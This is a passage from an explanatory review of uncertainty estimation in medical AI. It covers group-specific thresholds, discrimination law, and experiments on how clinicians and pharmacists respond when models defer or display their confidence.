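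Sensitivity doesn't depend on prevalence in this way, but the method may have exaggerated how much it varies between groups. The least accurate group consists almost entirely of images the model classified as positive, so its sensitivity had to be high and its specificity close to zero. Putting those images in a separate group also lowers the sensitivity in the others. A hospital could learn much of this more simply by checking how often positive predictions are right.

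Other results are harder to dismiss. In a group that included unusually many men with a high body mass index, the model detected only 10% of enlarged hearts. It detected 48% in men overall and 47% in morbidly obese patients, so checking sex and weight separately would not have revealed the problem. Two other groups had similar recorded characteristics, but the model's sensitivity was 39% in one and 15% in the other, and Bissoto and colleagues could not identify the reason. The 39% is uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way.

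They suggest sending patients in badly served groups to a specialist. This could catch confident errors that an uncertainty score would miss. The software can also assign a new patient to a group without knowing the diagnosis. But it would create a lot of work for specialists. In the group where the model caught 10% of enlarged hearts, about seven or eight patients in 100 had the condition, so a specialist would read 100 X-rays to find roughly seven enlarged hearts that the model had missed.

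Another option is to retrain the model to do better on a group where it performs poorly. Pacemakers were common in one of the worst groups, and retraining for that group raised the model's balanced accuracy on images with pacemakers from 70.0% to 73.2%. But only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, too few to rule out chance.

### Separate thresholds

Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining the threshold in each group before retraining a model. If two groups differ only by a shift in their scores, moving one group's threshold can equalise both false positives and missed cases. If the model ranks patients less accurately within one group, as it often did for age groups, no threshold can equalise both. Lowering the threshold for that group would catch more disease but add false positives.

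It is hard to set a threshold for a small group, just as it is hard to set a separate conformal cut-off. If the model catches 16 of a group's 20 confirmed cases, its true detection rate for that group could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. If it catches the same share of 200 cases, the range narrows to 74% to 85%. But if 5% of patients have the disease, a hospital needs about 4,000 patients from the group to find 200 cases.

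Developers can instead address the confidence score itself. In *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, Lee et al. (2021) train the model so that knowing a patient's group adds as little as possible to what its internal features already reveal about the diagnosis. A given level of confidence should then mean much the same in every group. They prove that if the group adds nothing, abstention improves performance in all groups, and they tested the method on CheXpert and other datasets. In practice, training only approximates this condition, and developers still have to know the groups beforehand.

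Setting thresholds by race also requires a reliable record of each patient's race. Entries can differ between a patient's admissions, so for the Boston patients Lotfinia and colleagues used the race the hospital had recorded most often. Hospitals could instead set thresholds by view, meaning how staff took the X-ray. Lotfinia and colleagues cite work by Lotter in which separate thresholds for each view reduced a racial difference in missed diagnoses. This approach would be easier to defend because it applies the same rule to patients of every race. It probably wouldn't remove the whole difference, since 102 of the 117 models still had significant racial differences in false positives when the researchers compared groups within the same hospital and view.

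*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines uncertainty thresholds under the United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010. A neutral rule can be indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and is not a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A shared uncertainty threshold could meet this definition if it flagged one ethnic group much more often. The paper lists group-specific thresholds among the less discriminatory alternatives that an organisation should consider.

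But treating someone less favourably because of their race is direct discrimination, which the law almost never allows, even with good motives. A patient who wasn't flagged, but would have been under another group's threshold, might argue that she was discriminated against in this way. It's unclear how a court would decide her case.

Public bodies in the UK have a further duty to look for bias. The Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. The court did not require proof that the software was biased. Sargeant and colleagues conclude that a public body should ask a supplier about calibration within groups before adopting a tool. A public hospital would presumably have to do the same.

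### Withholding the prediction or showing a warning

If software withholds uncertain predictions, people in small groups may go without a prediction most often. O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a standard non-medical dataset, in which they grouped people who had identical values on every recorded variable. Among non-white people, 37% were in groups of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people.

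Greater doubt about small groups can be perfectly reasonable. If $K$ of $N$ similar patients had a disease, one standard estimate of the next patient's risk is

$$\frac{K+1}{N+2}$$

The estimate is 20% when there are no cases among three patients, and about 1% when there are none among 100. The observed rate is zero in both groups, but the smaller group gives much weaker evidence that the true rate is low.

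O'Neill and Costello therefore object to abstaining just because a group is small. For a small group, their classifier relies on the larger groups its members belong to, and it abstains only when the data rule out both possible answers, as when exactly 50 of 100 identical people have the outcome. This would give minority patients more answers. In medicine, though, it would sometimes mean basing a patient's prediction on people who are less like her, which is when supporters of epistemic uncertainty most want the model to abstain.

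Sargeant and colleagues prefer showing a prediction with a warning to withholding it. When predictions are withheld, some people get a decision made with the software's help while others wait for one made without it. An organisation that withholds predictions would have to show that doing so reduces errors and that no less discriminatory method would work. A warning keeps everyone in the same process and preserves the information in the prediction.

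An uncertainty estimate can still lead to unfair decisions. Suppose a model predicts a heart attack in a woman and marks the prediction as uncertain. A doctor who tends to take women's chest pain less seriously may treat the warning as a reason to dismiss the prediction. Sargeant and colleagues cite evidence that most human overrides are no better than random or favour people who are already advantaged. If such overrides are common, a warning could leave a minority group worse off than the same prediction without one.

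Their cases concern loans and reoffending. Neither the software nor the person deciding can check whether someone will repay a loan in five years, but a radiologist can look at the X-ray herself or order another scan, so sending her the case is more likely to help. Withholding a prediction is also easier to defend for a far-OOD input than for a close call, where hiding a 55% risk removes information the doctor could have used.

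An organisation needs records of how people respond to warnings to find out whether the warnings lead to biased decisions. Sargeant and colleagues recommend logging the uncertainty, whether the software raised a flag, and whether the person agreed with the prediction and why. A hospital could then check whether doctors override flagged predictions more often for some patient groups than for others.

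## Do clinicians decide better when a model signals doubt?

Simulations of deferral, such as CoDoC's in breast screening, take the clinicians' answers from old records. If $m(x)$ is the model's answer for patient $x$ and $h(x)$ is the clinician's, the simulated team's answer is

$$t(x)=\begin{cases} h(x) & \text{if the model defers}\\ m(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The clinicians in those records didn't know that a model had been run on the patient's data and had returned no answer. The simulation assumes that knowing this would not have changed their decisions.

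### An experiment with 259 clinicians

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption on clinicians in nine US states who treat acute respiratory failure. Its three common causes are pneumonia, treated with antibiotics; heart failure, treated with diuretics; and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), treated with steroids. A patient can have any combination of the three, so each patient requires three separate decisions.

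The researchers wrote up the cases of 45 real patients from one academic hospital, and each clinician judged nine of them in an online survey. The first three came without AI. For the other six, a model scored each possible cause from 0 to 100. A randomly chosen group of 125 clinicians saw every score. For the other 134, the software hid the scores most likely to mislead them and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. Before they could continue, these clinicians had to confirm that a deferral could hide a high or a low score, and that they should judge for themselves.

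These results are for the 28 of 135 predictions that the software was set to withhold. About nine in ten of those 28 were wrong.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| True diagnoses missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
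| False diagnoses made | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Clinicians' treatment accuracy fell by 12 percentage points when they saw the model's mostly wrong predictions. Deferring to the clinicians by withholding those predictions recovered five of those points, and the remaining seven-point gap was not statistically significant. Withholding almost eliminated the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed significantly more needed treatments than they did without AI, about as many as when they saw the misleading predictions.

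The claim in the paper's full title that selective prediction "increases false negatives" is true only in comparison with having no AI. On these figures, a hospital that already shows every prediction would miss about as many needed treatments after switching to deferral, and would give fewer unneeded ones.

The results for diagnosis are more favourable. Diagnostic accuracy, which the researchers had registered in advance as their main outcome, recovered almost completely, and the rise in missed diagnoses was not statistically significant. The warning about undertreatment rests on a different measure and needs replication. It still deserves attention because Jabbour and colleagues think undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in this condition.

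The cases without AI also always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison with the baseline, but not the comparison between the two randomised groups.

### Why clinicians may read a deferral as a "no"

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the model's deferral as a sign that the condition was absent. Suppose the screen shows 85 for pneumonia and 20 for heart failure, and the model defers on COPD. A doctor might assume that any clear sign of COPD would have produced a high score. She might also stop looking for a second cause because pneumonia is on the screen and so comes to mind more easily, an effect psychologists call availability bias.

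The diagnosis figures fit either explanation. After a deferral, clinicians made fewer false diagnoses than they did with no AI but missed more true ones, as if they wanted stronger evidence before diagnosing the condition. They had all confirmed that they understood what a deferral meant, so explaining it once at the start may not be enough.

Missed treatments rose mostly among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice. Their rate was 13 percentage points higher with deferral than without AI, compared with two points higher among experienced users. Experienced users' treatment accuracy also returned fully to its baseline. This suggests training might help, but only 37 clinicians in the deferral group were experienced, and the researchers did not test the difference for significance. Experienced users were also older, more often male, and more often physicians.

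Medical training alone does not seem to explain the difference either. Deferral recovered 13 points of treatment accuracy for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whom the misleading predictions had hurt most, but only two points for physicians.

### A much weaker detector

In this experiment, Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, which no hospital could do when a patient arrives. They did this to separate clinicians' reactions from the quality of the detector. They also withheld a few correct predictions for realism, but the chest X-rays from Hanoi suggest that a real uncertainty score would perform far worse.

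A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. On the 107 predictions that everyone in the AI groups saw, clinicians' treatment accuracy was 76% without AI and about 82% with it. Combining this with the results for the other 28 gives the following totals for all 135 decisions:

| What clinicians see | Correct treatment decisions out of 135 |
|---|---|
| No AI | 99 |
| Every prediction | 102 |
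| Predictions withheld using the true diagnoses | 103 |
| Predictions withheld by a detector that finds half of the misleading ones | 102 |

The last row assumes the detector also withholds 28 predictions, 14 from the misleading set and 14 from the rest. Clinicians lose 14 mostly correct predictions and still see 14 misleading ones, which cancels the benefit of deferral. The estimate is probably optimistic, because it assumes clinicians treat those other 14 conditions as accurately as they would without AI. Differences of one or two decisions are also well within the study's margin of error.

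### When people do better after a deferral

An earlier experiment found that a deferral message could help. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 online participants whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. Each person judged 80 images on which a model had deferred, chosen so that the model's answer was right for exactly half. The researchers varied what people saw with each image. The accuracies for the last two messages below are calculated from the averages the researchers report.

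| Message with the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the model | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56% |
| The model deferred, plus its prediction | about 59% |

People did better when they were told that the model was unsure about an image, and Bondi and colleagues think this is because they concentrated harder. Showing them the prediction as well removed most of the gain, so in this direct comparison, withholding a doubtful prediction worked better than showing it with a warning.

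Participants tended to do worse on the images the model misclassified. Without seeing the model's prediction, their accuracy was 66% on images it classified correctly and 51% on those it got wrong. Most people would therefore have agreed with a correct prediction anyway, so seeing it could help only a minority. More people were undecided about the images the model got wrong and could be misled by its prediction. Their accuracy on those images fell to 42% when they saw the prediction alone.

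It's hard to say how far this applies to doctors. Most participants had no special expertise, and each image needed only one answer. A respiratory patient needs three, so a doctor who sees only two scores may draw a conclusion from the missing third. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results would hold for other data, other uses or other levels of expertise.

A hospital could also do the reverse and use AI only for uncertain cases. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* reports an AUROC of 0.830 for radiologists working alone, 0.840 when they saw the AI's interpretation, and 0.843 in this scenario. Restricting the AI's use made almost no difference.

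### Showing how confident the model is

Most software shows every prediction, so adding a confidence display would be a smaller change than withholding uncertain predictions. A good display would help doctors reject wrong advice without making them reject right advice. As a rough baseline, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that help from a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time when only the model was right, and resisted its advice 64.6% of the time when only they had been right, so both rates have room to improve.

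In the most detailed test of a confidence display, Lester, Rowell and colleagues asked 30 pharmacists to check whether the pills in a photograph matched the prescribed drug (*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, 2025). Each pharmacist made 100 checks without AI and 100 with it. Half saw only advice on whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. The other half also saw a histogram of 50 predictions from Monte Carlo dropout, with a narrow green peak when the model was confident and a flat, colourful spread when it wasn't. The researchers deliberately included far more AI errors than the model would normally make.

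The table gives the share of correct decisions:

| Pills | AI's advice | Checks with AI | No AI | Plain advice | Advice with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Reject | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong | Accept | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right | Accept | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right | Reject | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All | | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protected against the most dangerous kind of AI error here, advice to accept the wrong drug, but the evidence is weak. Fifteen pharmacists in each group made two such checks, so 83.3% and 76.7% differ by only two correct decisions, 25 versus 23 out of 30. The better result on the 22 wrong pills that the AI rejected is more convincing.

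The histogram also made pharmacists doubt good advice. Suppose a pharmacy fills 1,200 prescriptions a week, about the US average, and 18 contain the wrong pills. If the AI's advice were always right, pharmacists with the histogram would catch roughly one more of the 18 each week than those with plain advice, but would also reject about 60 more correct prescriptions. A pharmacy might accept that, since a second look is quick and a wrong drug can kill. The total number of correct prescriptions rejected would also be close to the number that pharmacists reject without any AI.

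Other studies give little reason to expect a large benefit from showing confidence:

- Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 28 health professionals on breast cancer diagnosis. High confidence scores raised their trust, but they relied on the system too much and became less accurate.
- *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports almost no effect on clinicians' own confidence. It averaged 7.82 when the display showed a confident prediction and 7.69 when it showed an uncertain one. With the certainty hidden, the averages were 7.54 and 7.47.
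- In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts judged predictions about blood cells. The researchers concluded that uncertainty scores alone were not enough to counter overconfidence in the model. They recommend explaining the source of the doubt, but five people answering nine questions can't settle whether that works.
- *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* found a benefit in mammography, but radiologists saw the model's certainty only together with a heat map, so its separate effect is unknown.

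Explanations may not protect doctors from bad predictions either. Miliard, in *JAMA research*, describes an earlier vignette study in which systematically biased predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by more than 11%, and image-based explanations did not reduce the harm.

Rezaeian and colleagues' result is the most worrying, because doctors who learn to be less careful when a model reports high confidence will be less likely to catch its confident errors. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found mixed results for AI tools in general, so even a tool that displayed its uncertainty perfectly might not help.

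### Ranges and sets of diagnoses

A range such as "70%, between 55% and 85%" gives a doctor a prediction and its uncertainty together. UCSF's *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes a planned randomised trial of such ranges. About 100 clinicians will each judge eight written cases of chest pain or breathlessness, with and without 95% intervals, and half of the AI predictions will be deliberately misleading. UCSF lists the trial as not yet recruiting. The researchers chose its size to detect an overall effect of the intervals on diagnostic accuracy. A hospital would most want to know whether intervals help specifically when the AI is wrong, but the trial may be too small to show this.

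Conformal prediction gives a set of possible diagnoses. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports experimental evidence that people can use such sets well, although the study was not clinical. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way to use a set is not well defined. A doctor who sees "pneumonia or heart failure" can't tell whether the model assigned them equal probabilities or gave one a much higher probability. She might treat both, order a test to tell them apart, or choose the one she already suspected. Probabilities of 62% and 33% would give her more information, if they were calibrated.

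### Uncertainty maps and review time

Korreman and Ren wanted maps that would direct radiotherapy clinicians to the uncertain edges of an outline. Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025) tested such maps in *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation*, with four experienced oncologists and scans from 35 past patients with prostate cancer. The oncologists first corrected the model's outlines without a map. At least four weeks later, they corrected the same original outlines again with a coloured overlay marking where ten versions of the model disagreed.

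Three of them worked faster with the map, by 14%, 15% and 33%, or between 0.7 and two minutes per patient. The fourth only estimated the times. But they always used the map second, so practice may explain some of the time saved, despite the four-week break.

The oncologists also made half as many edits in the areas of lowest uncertainty. This saves time where the outline is right, but they would be less likely to correct a confident mistake. They also said that less experienced colleagues might hesitate to edit outside the coloured areas. The ordinary outlines were already very good, so the study shows little about how oncologists would react to a map over a badly wrong outline.

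*Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* found a similar time saving. Nine physicians took an average of 39 seconds to review an outline with uncertainty information and 45 seconds without it. Their trust in the outlines rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, with the largest rise among residents, from 2.8 to 3.7. Higher trust, which researchers often count as a success, is an improvement only if physicians trust good outlines more and bad ones no more than before.

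Readers may also misunderstand colours and other visual signs of uncertainty. *Visualizing Uncertainty to Promote Clinicians' Understanding of Measurement Error* describes a study outside AI in which most teachers found blur and shading a confusing way to show uncertainty in test scores. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* warns that clinicians may mistake a map of the model's gaps in knowledge for a map of medically difficult areas.

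### Workload and false alerts

Showing uncertainty also gives clinicians more to look at, and the evidence conflicts on whether this slows them down. Lester and colleagues found that pharmacists decided faster with the histogram than with plain advice, taking, for example, 5.4 seconds instead of 6.3 to respond to correct advice to reject a pill. But the pharmacists who saw plain advice were on average about seven years older, which may explain some of the difference. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports eye-tracking results from 30 pharmacists in what appears to be the same experiment. Showing uncertainty made them look longer at the original pictures of the pills, which is hard to reconcile with faster decisions.

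False alerts clearly led pharmacists to reject more of the right pills. When the AI wrongly advised rejection, pharmacists rejected 14% of these pills with the histogram and 19% with plain advice, compared with about 5% without AI. Pharmacists with the histogram were slower than those without AI only when the alert was false.

Alert fatigue is the opposite problem, in which staff see so many false alarms that they stop responding. The pharmacists kept taking the alerts seriously even though 16 of the AI's 38 recommendations to reject were wrong. But their sessions lasted only about an hour, and fatigue might take weeks to develop. Nurses using COMPOSER rarely dismissed a sepsis alert, but they received very few. Neither result shows how staff would react to a detector that flags a tenth of all patients every day.

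### Asking for information, and tests on real patients

Software could also tell the doctor what would resolve the doubt. *AI's new prescription* (Shryock, 2026) describes a proposal from MIT researchers for "humble AI", which adds a component to an existing model to check whether the model's certainty exceeds the evidence. If it does, the component suggests a specific test or a specialist consultation. Doctors are less likely to mistake "get a BNP test to check for heart failure" for "no heart failure" than they are a bare deferral. However, these suggestions could lead to many unnecessary tests. In an experiment without doctors, Yang and Wu let a language model choose its own questions, and the answers did not clearly make its diagnoses more accurate.

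The experiments with clinicians described here used written cases, past scans or mock prescriptions, so none of them changed a patient's care. Jabbour and colleagues note that clinicians may feel more pressure to be accurate with real patients, which could change how much they rely on AI. On a ward, clinicians can examine the patient again, ask a colleague or wait for another result, so they might handle a deferral better than they did in a survey, but they might also be busier and miss it.

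Of the four approaches, only withholding predictions has some history of use on real patients, in COMPOSER, although nurses apparently got no message when it withheld one. A hospital could test whether such a message helps by randomly assigning wards to software that either shows it or doesn't, and comparing how many sepsis cases each group of wards treats late.
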